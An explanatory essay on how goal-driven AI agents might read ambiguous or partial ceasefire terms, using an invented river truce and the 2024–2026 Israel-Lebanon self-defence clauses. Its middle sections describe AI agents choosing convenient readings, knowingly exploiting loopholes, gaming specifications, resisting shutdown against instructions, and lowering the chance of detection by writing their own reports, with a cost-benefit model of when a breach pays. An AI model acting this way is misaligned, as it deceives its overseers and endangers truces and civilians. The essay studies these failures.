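# How AI agents might interpret ambiguous or partial ceasefire terms

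## What a ceasefire requires and how its terms reach an AI agent

A ceasefire, or truce, is an arrangement that suspends fighting without ending the war. Some ceasefires stop all combat between two armies. Many are partial or ambiguous. They may ban offensive action but leave each side a right of self-defence, cover one city but not the next, or start at an hour that the two sides understand differently. Soldiers have always had to work out what such terms require of them. Armed forces now also use AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions over many steps to pursue an objective. An agent with a military objective faces the same problem when a ceasefire begins. The terms may allow more than one reading, and sometimes the mission can continue under one reading but must stop under another.

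What the agent does at that point depends partly on how its developers built it and partly on the wording of the ceasefire terms. International law does little to fix what those terms mean.

### No single definition

According to the London policy institute Chatham House, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, defines none of the terms commonly used for a suspension of fighting. UN DPPA's *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022), a handbook from the UN's political department, likewise says that no universally accepted definition exists, so the parties decide in negotiations what a ceasefire means for them. Their definitions vary so much that one ceasefire's terms can't be inferred from another's. In 2006 the government of Burundi and a rebel movement defined their ceasefire as an end to acts including violence against civilians, torture, the recruitment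 of children and the promotion of genocidal ideologies. Liberia's 1993 ceasefire prohibited importing arms, altering or attacking military positions and using propaganda to incite hostilities.

What a ceasefire requires depends almost entirely on its agreed terms. Peter Konchak, a US Army lawyer, concludes in the Lieber Institute's *Ceasefire in International Armed Conflict* (2024) that while an open-ended general ceasefire holds, its terms, and not the peacetime rules on self-defence, govern when the parties may use force against each other. Other scholars disagree, chiefly about when a side may start fighting again. Konchak does find one duty in every ceasefire, a ban on "offensive military operations", but it is narrow. Chatham House advises parties to write down whether they may still lay mines, move troops and supplies or build defensive lines, because a ban on attacks doesn't settle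 any of these questions.

Related arrangements differ mostly in purpose and finality. A humanitarian pause stops the fighting for a limited time, usually in a limited area, so that aid workers can do a particular job. A six-day pause in Yemen in 2018 let a cholera vaccination campaign reach more than 306,000 people. An armistice is usually a more formal military agreement. *Levie on the Law of War* defines a general armistice as a cessation of all hostilities, normally for a long or indefinite period, that applies to all the forces of both sides wherever they are. Only a peace treaty or peace agreement ends a conflict permanently, according to the American Red Cross' *Ceasefires and IHL* (2025). The Korean peninsula technically remains at war, as AP notes, because no peace treaty followed the 1953 armistice.

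These labels are weak evidence of what a document contains. The American Red Cross treats a ceasefire as binding and a truce as non-binding, but Chatham House and UN DPPA find that people use the words interchangeably, and Lawfare reports that states largely treat them as synonyms. A lieutenant or a piece of software that inferred the duties from the title would be guessing. The word "ceasefire" also doesn't imply that all fighting stops. The Media Line's *When a Ceasefire Isn’t Really a Ceasefire* notes that one may cover only certain areas, weapons, targets or hours of the day. Any of these limits makes it a partial ceasefire.

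The text of a ceasefire is sometimes unpublished, and sometimes of little help even to those who have it. The American Red Cross observed in June 2025 that the parties to that month's ceasefire between the United States, Israel and Iran had not released its details. The analyst Daniel Sobelman told AP that in the Middle East conflicts of 2026, the working rules emerge through "violent bargaining" over what counts as a violation. President Trump said that in that region "a ceasefire is when you're shooting in a more moderate manner". Rules of this kind exist only in what each side tolerates, so an agent that has only the agreement does not have them.

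### Ambiguity, vagueness and silence

Unclear terms go wrong in different ways.

- Ambiguity: the words have two distinct meanings. "No attacks on ports and airfields used by civilians" protects either every port or only the ports that civilians use.
- Vagueness: the words have one meaning but no sharp boundary. "Heavy weapons shall stay away from the border" clearly bans a tank at the fence, and nobody can name the metre at which the ban stops.
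- Silence: the parties never addressed the case. A truce that lists artillery, tanks and aircraft gives no answer about a cyberattack on a power station.

Ambiguity, vagueness and silence need different remedies. Someone who meets an ambiguous term can ask which meaning the drafters intended, and a one-word answer may settle it. With a vague term, somebody has to draw a line that the text does not contain, and another reasonable person would have drawn it elsewhere. Silence requires a default, either that whatever the truce does not ban is allowed or that whatever it does not allow is banned. The first default would let an armed system act where the second would require it to hold back.

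UN DPPA treats all this as a drafting problem. Misunderstandings from ambiguous text, or from a change of key personnel, can lead to violations that restart the war. The handbook recommends a glossary of agreed terms, one authentic text in a single language, and withdrawal steps that the parties settle in advance instead of "agreeing to agree" later. This is sound advice for parties who can agree, but two governments that cannot agree on a line may well prefer a vague one to no truce. The Media Line argues that modern ceasefires often survive because they leave hard questions unresolved, including when self-defence becomes a violation.

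Deliberately vague terms are especially hard for an AI agent, or anyone else, to comply with in good faith. The natural response to an unclear instruction is to look for what the people who agreed the term or issued the order intended. If both governments signed a phrase because each could interpret it in its own way, they had no common intention to find. The agent can then look only to the intention of its own chain of command, which is narrower and sometimes more convenient.

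### From the agreement to the machine

Negotiators write ceasefire terms, such as a ban on "offensive operations", for people rather than machines. Several groups of people rework these terms before any system acts on them, and each reworking can lose some of their meaning.

A government first turns the agreement into an order to its own forces, perhaps "cease all attacks". That order can leave out what the other side thought it was getting, what the mediator said in the room, and the exceptions that, in The Media Line's phrase, the sides "quietly reserve for themselves". Translation can also alter the wording. For this reason, UN DPPA wants mediators to press the parties to brief their own command structures. Chatham House adds that a truce often begins some days after it is adopted, and that commanders should use that time to instruct their troops.

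Military staff then turn the order into rules of engagement, which tell forces when, where and how they may use force. "Cease all attacks" might become "fire only in response to a hostile act or hostile intent", that is, to an attack or the threat of an imminent one. A sentry can apply this rule, but it leaves out the purpose of the truce and restricts only firing. It doesn't prohibit laying mines, which the negotiators may have regarded as offensive.

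In the last step, an operator or engineer converts the rules into written instructions for an AI agent, or into a boundary on a digital map, a list of target types and a start time for a weapon. An autonomous weapon may receive an operational area and target parameters before launch and then select and engage targets independently, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*. A boundary and a list cannot express "hostile intent". They must also be exact, even if nobody has resolved the vague terms behind them, and the finished map does not show where the person drawing the boundary had to guess. UN DPPA asks the parties to agree on the type, scale and source of the maps they use, since two armies with different maps could both obey the same sentence and still disagree about which side of a line a village is on.

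Settings also become outdated. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance found it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. US policy does not make clear whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one. The commander approved an attack on a formation, but a setting such as "tanks in this area" would leave out that detail. A ceasefire that started while the drones were in the air would pose the same problem, and jamming would make it worse by blocking any new order. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) argues that once the enemy jams a drone, only the inputs from before the launch still count for legal responsibility, and gives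 this as one reason for a treaty.

Some ceasefire terms are fairly easy to turn into instructions for an AI agent. The 1991 military agreements for Western Sahara set out a buffer strip 5 km wide that armed forces may not enter, and a restricted area 30 km wide where they may not fire weapons, move troops or fly military aircraft. A programmer could enter most of these rules directly. Terms that depend on purpose, such as "offensive", or on a judgement about what somebody else is about to do, are much harder to encode.

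### What AI does in armed forces in late 2026

Much of it is decision support. The Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and the company Palantir develops, combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), defense officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign of 2026. They also say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day.

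Planning agents are newer. Tucker (2026) describes one in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. The Azerbaijani news agency Report, summarizing a US audit in *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), says the US Marine Corps is testing a network of AI agents that help battalions and smaller units make decisions when they have lost contact with command. A unit that has lost contact would also be unable to ask command about unclear ceasefire terms.

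The closest reported case to an AI system handling ceasefire terms comes from the Iran campaign. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* describes a tool built by specialists at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. The tool collected State Department cables and summarised those on access, basing and overflight restrictions. The people who had to observe these diplomatic limits on military action received them through software, so a summary that omitted a condition would have misstated the limit to them.

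Weapons that select their targets after launch are also in use. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a swarm of ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years ago and killed at least two combatants. In July 2026 a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. On Just Security's reading of Pentagon policy, the United States does not appear to authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons like these at present, though the Pentagon has not said so directly. The Pentagon does plan an Autonomous Warfare Command, with initial capability due by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). UN talks in November 2026 ended without binding rules.

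Only some of these systems could interpret a ceasefire at all. The Zaporizhzhia drone matched sensor data against a category that people had chosen. It could not have interpreted the text of a truce, so if its settings had breached one, the misreading would have been a human's. A system built on a language model can take in an order or a treaty clause and produce a plan that depends on what the words mean. The Transportation Command tool and agents that plan from written orders are systems of this kind. Maven fits only partly, since much of its work is sorting and displaying data.

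The two kinds can also work together. A planning agent could write the search area and target list for a group of drones, which would then act on its interpretation of the truce with no means of checking it. Just Security expects a similar arrangement, in which autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any single weapon, while Pentagon definitions still centre on the weapon. Supervision may not catch a misreading of the truce. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

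### An invented truce

The following truce is fictional, as are the armies, the town and the agent. Two armies face each other across a river. After a week of talks they sign an agreement with three clauses and no map, glossary or annex:

> 1. The parties shall cease offensive operations in the river zone.
> 2. Each party keeps its right of self-defence.
> 3. This agreement takes effect at midnight.

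The army on the west bank uses an AI agent that runs on a language model. Before the talks began, its operators gave it the objective of preventing rocket fire on a town on their side of the river. The rockets come from the east. The agent can read orders and sensor reports, make plans and send out drones, some of them armed. On the evening of the signing, the operators add the three clauses to its instructions and leave the objective unchanged.

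## How a goal-driven agent could come to choose a convenient reading

Twenty minutes after midnight, a camera picks up a crew assembling a rocket launcher among the trees on the east bank. Nobody has fired since the truce began. The agent sends an armed drone across the river and destroys the launcher. On one reading of the three clauses, this was self-defence, because the rockets would have hit the town. On another, it was an offensive operation in the river zone. Suppose commanders on both sides had meant the stricter reading, which allowed fire only while a launch was under way. Then the agent got the truce wrong, but we can't tell why from the strike alone.

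### Four behaviours that can look alike

The agent may have made an honest mistake. Perhaps it took "offensive operations" to mean troops crossing the river, and would have read the words that way whatever its mission was.

The agent's objective may also have biased its reading. An agent told to prevent rocket fire could judge the case for striking to be stronger than it was. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means playing up the reasons for a conclusion one already wants and playing down the reasons against it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found motivated reasoning in language models that they had trained towards one behaviour and then instructed to do the opposite.

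A third possibility is loophole exploitation, in which the agent follows a possible reading while knowing that its commanders meant another. *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* (Murthy, Parece and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a child who must eat "some beans" before dessert and eats two. According to *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, people exploit loopholes when their goals conflict with someone else's but they are under pressure to cooperate. The river agent is in a similar position because its operators want the rockets stopped and the truce kept.

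In an open breach, the agent acts against every possible reading of the words. The strike on the launcher was not an open breach, because the clauses can be read as allowing it. The same flight would have been one if the operators had added "no drone crosses the river after midnight". Language models do sometimes defy instructions that plain. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism after being explicitly told not to. An observer on the east bank could not tell any of these behaviours from the others, because the observer sees the drone but not the agent's orders.

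None of them requires a wish to break the truce. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for what an agent intends. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under a different action would have made the other action just as good. In the paper's example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys somebody else's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. A guarantee that the car would burn would not change his mind, so he did not intend to destroy it. By this test, the river agent intends to stop the rockets. The damage to the truce is a side effect, even if the agent foresaw it, and an investigator who searched the agent's records for hostility to the truce might find none.

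### What evidence would tell them apart

The reasoning that an agent writes down before it acts gives only limited help in detecting whether it chose a convenient reading. Howe and Carroll point out that this text can faithfully record the agent's reasoning and still mislead, because the reasoning itself was slanted. In their experiments, a small monitoring model sometimes approved a violation after reading the reasoning, though it had caught the same violation from the answer alone.

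Changing the situation and running the agent again in simulation is more informative. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) used three such checks in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*. They asked the model separately what the other party wanted, included unambiguous cases to see whether the model would accept a bad outcome when the rule left it no choice, and reversed the payoffs. In one test, a model acting as a tax agent applied an ambiguous tax rule, and in a paired version the researchers swapped the high and low rates. A model that pays the lower rate in both versions is choosing its reading by the result, because a model that always parsed the rule the same way would pay the lower rate in only one.

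All three checks can be applied to the river example. Reversing the payoffs means asking the agent whether an eastern drone would break the truce by destroying a western launcher in the same circumstances.

| Behaviour | Asked what the commanders meant | Asked about the same strike by the eastern army | Given an unmistakable ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest misreading | Gives the wrong reading | Calls it self-defence too | Obeys |
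| Reading biased by the objective | Gives the convenient reading | Calls it a breach | Obeys, or argues that the ban does not apply |
| Knowing loophole exploitation | Gives the intended reading | Calls it a breach | Obeys |
| Open breach | Gives the intended reading | Calls it a breach | Breaks it |

The table describes tendencies over many runs, so a single strike will seldom match one row cleanly. It also assumes that the agent answers truthfully. An agent that knowingly exploits a loophole has a reason to claim it misunderstood, and it would then look like an agent with a biased reading.

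### When a breach has a price

Economists have a standard way to describe somebody who breaks rules when it pays. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. A version for an agent under a truce needs four quantities:

- V, the gain to the mission from the act
- q, the chance that the act breaches the intended reading
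- d, the chance that somebody counts a breach against the agent
- C, the penalty if they do

The expected cost of the act is q × d × C, so an agent that treats a breach as a cost acts when

V > q·d·C

Suppose destroying the launcher is worth 10, the chance of a breach is 0.3 and the penalty is 100. If somebody counts only one breach in five, d is 0.2 and the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6. That is less than 10, so the agent strikes. If somebody counts every breach, d is 1 and the expected penalty is 30, so the agent doesn't strike. Its choice switches at d = 1/3, even though the truce and the agent's understanding of it stay the same.

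Unclear wording lowers the expected penalty for a breach. If d stays at 0.2 but the ban is so plain that q is 1, the expected penalty rises to 20 and the agent does not strike. So with the same penalty and monitoring, an agent can obey every clear order and still strike under a vague one. Operators who had tested it only on clear orders would have learned little about how it would behave at the river.

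The same agent might ask for clarification, but only if the answer comes fast enough. If replies were instant and reliable, it would get permission seven times in ten and gain 10 each time, for an average of 7, compared with 10 − 6 = 4 for striking without asking. But the crew may fire or drive off while the agent waits. If the chance that the launcher is still there when the reply arrives drops below about 57%, striking at once scores better.

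The meaning of C is not obvious when the offender is a machine. A soldier who breaks a truce may face a court martial. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) notes that an AI agent has no such personal liability to fear, so unless its designers build in respect for the law, its main reason to obey is to keep the people it works for out of trouble. C would then be the agent's estimate of the harm to its own side, or a penalty that its developers applied in training. d could be low on a dark river where each army blames the other, and the agent can lower it further if it also writes the report on the strike.

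### When a breach is off the table

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast two attitudes to law. The "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes cares only about what will happen to him if he breaks a rule, so he would break one if the benefit outweighed the penalty. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described an "internal point of view", in which people accept a rule as a standard for their conduct, whether or not they think it morally right. People dispute whether an AI system can hold such a view, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers can design one to act as if it did.

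An agent of this second kind treats the term as a limit. It discards the actions that would breach the truce and picks the best of those that remain, so V doesn't affect which actions are allowed. For the agent that treats a breach as a penalty, a high enough V can outweigh that penalty. If V rises from 10 to 31, the agent strikes even when somebody counts every breach. In a war, someone can nearly always argue for a higher V, particularly when rockets are aimed at a town.

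Doubt about what the terms mean makes a limit harder to apply, because few useful actions have no chance of breaching the truce. The operators would have to set a ceiling, for instance by allowing only actions with less than a 15% chance of a breach. The agent must then estimate that chance for each action it considers, and a convenient reading of the terms can make those estimates too low.

### How a search finds its own permission

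An agent that respects the ceiling and has no bias might draw up 100 ways to stop the rockets. It could strike the launcher, strike the truck that brought it, jam the crew's radios, or scare the crew off by flying low over the trees, each at several times and with several kinds of drone. In this example, every action has a true q of 0.5. The agent's estimates of q are right on average, but their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15.

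About two-thirds of the estimates will fall between 0.35 and 0.65, but the agent is looking for an action it is allowed to take, so it picks the one with the lowest estimate. The lowest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, which here gives 0.5 − 2.51 × 0.15, or about 0.12. That is under the ceiling, so the agent can report in good faith that it has found an action with a 12% risk of breaching the truce, when the real risk is 50%.

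A single action would fall below the 15% ceiling about one time in a hundred. When the agent considers a hundred actions, at least one falls below it in about 63% of searches. More thorough planning makes this worse because the lowest estimate drops as the agent considers more candidates, from an average of 0.27 with ten to about 0.01 with a thousand.

This is a form of the optimiser's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. This happens because the chosen option is likely to be one whose value was overestimated. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustments to the estimates, and some planning methods account for uncertainty about the rule in a related way.

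My numbers would be wrong for most real cases, so the assumptions matter.

Some of the 100 actions would actually be safer than others, and the search would help the agent find them. The errors would also not be fully independent, since an agent that misunderstands "offensive" will misjudge many actions in the same direction. If all the candidates share half of the error variance, the lowest estimate averages about 0.23, which is over the ceiling. But the shared error is an honest misreading, and comparing the candidates will not reveal it.

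Training can also select convenient readings. If developers reward an agent for completing missions, versions that read restrictions loosely will complete more of them, and training will strengthen whatever produced the loose reading. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they trained a model for reward alone in simulated regulations and it rediscovered real loopholes without being told to look for them.

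### Specification gaming

AI researchers knew of a similar problem, specification gaming, well before anyone thought of having a language model interpret a truce. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that satisfies "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In a classic example from 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its designers wanted it to finish the race quickly but rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track, so it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

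By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 such cases. They blame the task description, not the learning algorithm, which did what it was built to do. They also warn that a better algorithm may find an unintended solution that a weaker one would miss, much as a longer search finds a lower estimate of q.

Murthy and colleagues object to calling such behaviour loophole exploitation, because the boat agent did not work out what its designers wanted and then choose to do something else. To accuse it of cheating, they write, is like calling a collapsed bridge lazy. Their objection is sound for the boat agent, since specification gaming describes only a result, while loophole exploitation also requires knowing what the other person meant. A language model, unlike the boat agent, can know this. Some of the models that Choi and colleagues tested correctly identified the intended meaning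 but acted on the other reading.

### Whose intention counts

A deliberately vague truce differs from both earlier examples because the two sides have no common intention about what the vague terms mean. The designers of the boat race had an obvious goal, and the launcher example assumed that both sets of commanders meant the stricter reading.

Even ordinary company rules can be ambiguous. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines a test in which AI agents handle airline bookings under a written policy. The policy bans changes to basic economy flights but lets any passenger change cabin. It doesn't say whether an agent may upgrade a passenger first and then change the flight, though the airline could settle this by adding a sentence. When the maintainers revised the test, they marked this workaround correct in one task and wrong in another, without changing the policy. An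 agent that "failed" may only have read the policy differently from the person who wrote the answer key.

If the two armies shared an understanding, even an unwritten one, that is the intended reading. Otherwise, the agent should follow the reading given by a person in its own chain of command who has the authority to decide. Choosing between the readings means deciding how far to risk the truce to protect the town, which is a political decision that someone should be accountable for.

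Commanders may pick the convenient reading themselves. The agent's obedience then wouldn't protect the truce, though it would be clear who was responsible. But O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should be loyal to the people they act for only within the law. On that view, a commander can't authorise an illegal strike by calling it a reading of clause 2.

A harder objection is that whether the war restarts often depends on how the enemy reads the terms. If the eastern army sees the strike as an attack, it will probably fire back, whatever the western commanders meant by "offensive". But if the agent had to obey the eastern reading, the eastern army could forbid any defence of the town by calling it offensive. The agent should therefore use the enemy's reading to predict the consequences of a strike, and report it to its commanders so they can decide what to do.

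At twenty past midnight the agent may have no statement from anyone. It still isn't free to choose a reading just because the parties had no common intention. It can consider what its commanders would probably say if asked, and people who signed a truce that evening probably did not want it to end within half an hour.

### Agents that may show none of this

The decision model applies to an agent with something to gain from one of the readings. An agent that only logs the launchers it sees gains nothing from either. The kind of objective also matters, because "prevent rocket fire" has no end point, unlike "cover the withdrawal until 23:00", and every launcher on the far bank threatens it. Developers could also train an agent to treat its commanders' intention as the goal. A strike the commanders did not want would then have no value to the agent, even if the wording could be read to allow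 it. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that people design these systems and can refuse to deploy the ones that behave badly. Some of the models that Choi and colleagues tested did not exploit available loopholes, even when their goal gave them a reason to.

This works well against biased readings and knowing exploitation because it removes the motive for both. It helps less with honest misreading, and it does not stop the optimiser's curse, which affects even a well-meaning agent when it searches through many possible actions for one that looks permitted.

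Later training could also undo an agent's training to follow intent. The models in Howe and Carroll's experiments twisted written principles that conflicted with what their training had rewarded. The river agent received both its objective and the truce as written instructions, so the finding applies directly to it only if its developers had also rewarded it for completing missions. A developer of military agents would have an obvious reason to do so.

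## Bans on offensive action that keep a right of self-defence

The river truce bans offensive operations and keeps a right of self-defence. Israel and Lebanon accepted the same combination in November 2024. They have since reworded it twice and still disagree about which strikes it allows.

### The November 2024 terms

Israel had been fighting Hezbollah, an armed Lebanese group backed by Iran, for more than a year when the United States and France announced the ceasefire terms. De Rivière and Thomas-Greenfield (2024) sent the text to the UN Security Council on behalf of the two mediating governments in *Letter dated 29 November 2024*.

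In paragraph 2, Israel agrees not to carry out "any offensive military operations against Lebanese targets" by land, air or sea. Lebanon's government agrees to prevent Hezbollah and other armed groups from carrying out "any operations against Israel". The word "offensive" limits only Israel's commitment. Paragraph 4 adds that neither country gives up its "inherent right of self-defense, consistent with international law". The text defines neither "offensive" nor "self-defense".

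Israel and Lebanon are to report alleged violations of the deal to a committee known as the Mechanism. The United States chairs the committee, which monitors the deal together with France and UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping force in southern Lebanon. Lebanon's army was to dismantle unauthorised military sites, starting south of the Litani river, while Israeli troops withdrew within 60 days.

Hezbollah is not a party to the arrangement between Israel and Lebanon. The Lieber Institute's *The Suspension of Hostilities in the Israel-Hezbollah Armed Conflict* (2024) concludes that the arrangement isn't a binding treaty even between those two states, partly because nobody signed it. But it also finds an implicit ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah with the same core terms, because both had signalled that they wanted to stop fighting and then largely did.

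### What the word "planned" adds

Heavy fighting returned in early March 2026. On 16 April the US State Department announced a ten-day truce. Reuters (2026) reports that, according to Washington, both governments had agreed to the text. UNSCOL's *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2026) records a three-week extension a week later. The full text, in Jewish Virtual Library's *Ten Day Cessation of Hostilities to Enable Peace Negotiations* (2026), lets Israel take any "necessary" measures in self-defence at any time against "planned, imminent, or ongoing attacks".

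The two countries and the United States then signed a longer framework on 26 June, which the Center for Israel Education (2026) reprints. The self-defence clause changed each time.

| | November 2024 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the right | Israel and Lebanon | Israel | Israel and Lebanon |
| Attacks named | None | Planned, imminent or ongoing | None |
| Limit in the clause | International law | "Necessary" measures | UN Charter and international law |
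| Body to oversee the terms | The Mechanism | None in the text | A military coordination group |

Anyone nearby can see an ongoing attack, and an imminent one usually leaves signs, such as a crew loading a launcher. A planned attack may be months away and exist only in a document or a conversation. Armies draw up plans that they never carry out. As long as Hezbollah has rockets and commanders, Israel can suspect that it is planning something, so a right to act against "planned" attacks could allow a strike on almost any day of the truce.

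In the stricter sense of "planned", someone must have a plan for a particular attack, and a shed full of rockets doesn't prove that such a plan exists. An agent applying that sense would need evidence of a target or a date. But that evidence usually comes from intercepted messages and informants, which the other side can't inspect and may not believe.

The April text also reverses the order of the 2024 text, which bans offensive operations and then preserves self-defence. The April text grants the right first and says that "besides this" Israel will not carry out offensive operations, so the ban covers only operations that the right does not cover. It also drops the reference to international law, but Israel is still bound by that law. In discussing strikes that preceded the April truce, the International Bar Association's Human Rights Institute (IBAHRI, 2026) said that political agreements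 do not justify force that international law forbids.

Short versions of the April terms narrowed or omitted the right of self-defence. Jewish Virtual Library's introduction describes a right to act against "imminent threats" but leaves out "planned". President Trump wrote on social media that Israel was "PROHIBITED" from bombing Lebanon, and mentioned no exception. Less than an hour later, an Israeli drone reportedly killed at least one person in southern Lebanon, according to Common Dreams' *Israel Strikes Lebanon Less Than an Hour After Trump Says It's 'PROHIBITED'* (2026). Common Dreams could not establish what imminent attack the day's strikes were meant to prevent. An AI agent briefed only from Trump's post would have ruled out strikes that could be defended under the full text.

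The June framework drops the word "planned" and adds that no third party may exercise the right of self-defence for either state. Just Security's *The Israel-Lebanon Framework Agreement* (2026) takes this as a reference to Hezbollah and Iran. No clause settles whether the April wording has lapsed. The Israeli army's guidelines for its soldiers that month were simpler. *Despite US-Iran MOU demanding ceasefire, these are the actions* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) reports that they told soldiers to stay inside the Yellow Line, which marks off the part of southern Lebanon that Israel holds, and to "respond to any threat or launch". A programmer would probably receive this wording, and "any threat" is wider than "imminent attack".

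### Narrow defence, wide defence and enforcement

The Lieber Institute analysis begins with a practical distinction between defensive and offensive operations. A defensive operation counters an attack that is under way or imminent, using no more force than the situation requires, while an offensive one mainly aims to weaken the enemy. On this narrow reading, Israel could strike a crew about to fire a rocket, but not rockets delivered the week before.

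The analysis then argues that paragraph 4 allows more, because "inherent right" comes from Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack. That right can cover a response to a whole campaign of attacks, so if Hezbollah's campaign is still going on, Israel may use necessary and proportionate force against it even when no rocket attack is imminent. In the analysis's example, Hezbollah uses the truce to replenish its rockets, and an Israeli operation against those supplies does not breach the arrangement.

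The wording gives this wide reading some support. A ban on "offensive" operations already permits defensive fire, so paragraph 4 would add nothing if it meant only narrow defence. But drafters often repeat themselves to be safe, and the rest of the document supports a narrower reading. It gives Lebanon's army the job of finding and removing weapons, with help from the Mechanism. If Israel may bomb the same weapons whenever it finds them, it is hard to see why the parties spent several paragraphs on that procedure.

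Israeli leaders have also claimed to be enforcing the ceasefire. Shepparton News (2024) quotes a post in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu promised to respond to every Hezbollah violation, "minor and major". This goes beyond wide self-defence, since a violation need not threaten anybody. ABC News' *Hezbollah fires into Israel-held area after multiple Israeli strikes in Lebanon* quotes a video statement in which Foreign Minister Gideon Saar gave an example. He said Israel was striking Hezbollah fighters in the south when it identified them or saw them trying to move weapons, and called their presence there "the most basic violation of the understandings". The deal had given them 60 days to leave, and fewer than seven had passed.

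The Lieber Institute analysis concludes that Lebanon's failure to keep a non-binding commitment does not entitle Israel to use force under either the arrangement or international law. The Badil's *Flagrant Firepower* reaches the same conclusion about Resolution 1701, the 2006 Security Council resolution that the arrangement was supposed to implement, but concedes that Lebanon has not fully met its obligations and that Hezbollah still operates as an armed group outside state control.

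An air strike on a rocket store could count as wide self-defence or as enforcement, depending on the reason for it. An agent that has to justify its strikes could therefore pick whichever reason its rules allow.

Some lawyers also reject the wide reading. Maryam Jamshidi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, says in Drop Site News' *Lebanon Ceasefire Had Built-in Loopholes for Israel* that the agreement gives Israel "very wide latitude" because it permits defensive attacks without defining them, while restricting Hezbollah completely. Jamshidi accuses Israel of exploiting the loopholes and ignoring the spirit of the deal. In Al Jazeera's *Gaza, Iran, Lebanon*, the lawyer Toby Cadman accepts that Article 51 covers attacks that have happened or are genuinely imminent, but denies that it is "a standing licence for preventive strikes". An older dispute concerns whether violence by a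 non-state group can trigger a state's right of self-defence at all, which Just Security calls "at best controversial".

Israel's case rests on what happened after 2006. Resolution 1701 also called for Lebanon's army to take control of the south, but the army never did, and Hezbollah went on operating there. That failure gives Israel a reason to act before it is attacked again. In the June framework, Israel attributes its military actions solely to the attacks, threat and "hostile intent" of armed groups, and says that disarming them would end any need for such action. In September, its foreign ministry listed weapons storage and rebuilding among Hezbollah's violations, according to Naharnet's *Israel accuses Hezbollah of repeatedly violating ceasefire agreement* (2026). UNIFIL's finds support part of this. In the truce's first year, peacekeepers handed more than 360 abandoned weapons caches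 to Lebanon's army, Truthout reports.

In June 2026, an Israeli official told the news site Ynet that a ceasefire means the end of offensive operations, but that if Israel detects an attack coming, it will strike the target wherever it is, including in Beirut. The Russian outlet News.ru relayed the remarks.

The wide reading of the 2024 text is plausible, though the text's safeguards fit the narrow reading better. The text barely supports enforcement. There may also be relevant terms outside the text. Drop Site News cites a Haaretz report that Washington gave Israel a letter recognising its "freedom of action" in Lebanon if Hezbollah tried to grow stronger. If the report is correct, Israel and its main ally shared an understanding that Lebanon had not publicly accepted and that nobody could have inferred from the published text.

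### The exchange of 2 December 2024

Before Hezbollah fired anything that Monday, the sixth day of the truce, Israel carried out at least four air strikes and an artillery barrage in southern Lebanon, ABC News reported, citing Lebanese state media. One strike killed a person on a motorcycle and another killed a corporal in the security services. The Israeli military said it was "thwarting threats to Israeli civilians" and gave no details. Nabih Berri, the speaker of Lebanon's parliament, had by then accused Israel of more than 50 violations, including demolitions and drone flights.

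Hezbollah then launched two projectiles towards an Israeli position in the Shebaa Farms, disputed land that Israel holds. They landed in open ground and injured nobody. Hezbollah called this a "defensive and warning response" and said its complaints to the mediators had been futile. It may have read the terms carefully when choosing the target. The Hezbollah-affiliated newspaper al-Akhbar, as summarised in the Meir Amit Center's *Spotlight on Terrorism* (2024), reported that the group picked the Shebaa Farms because Resolution 1701 does not cover them.

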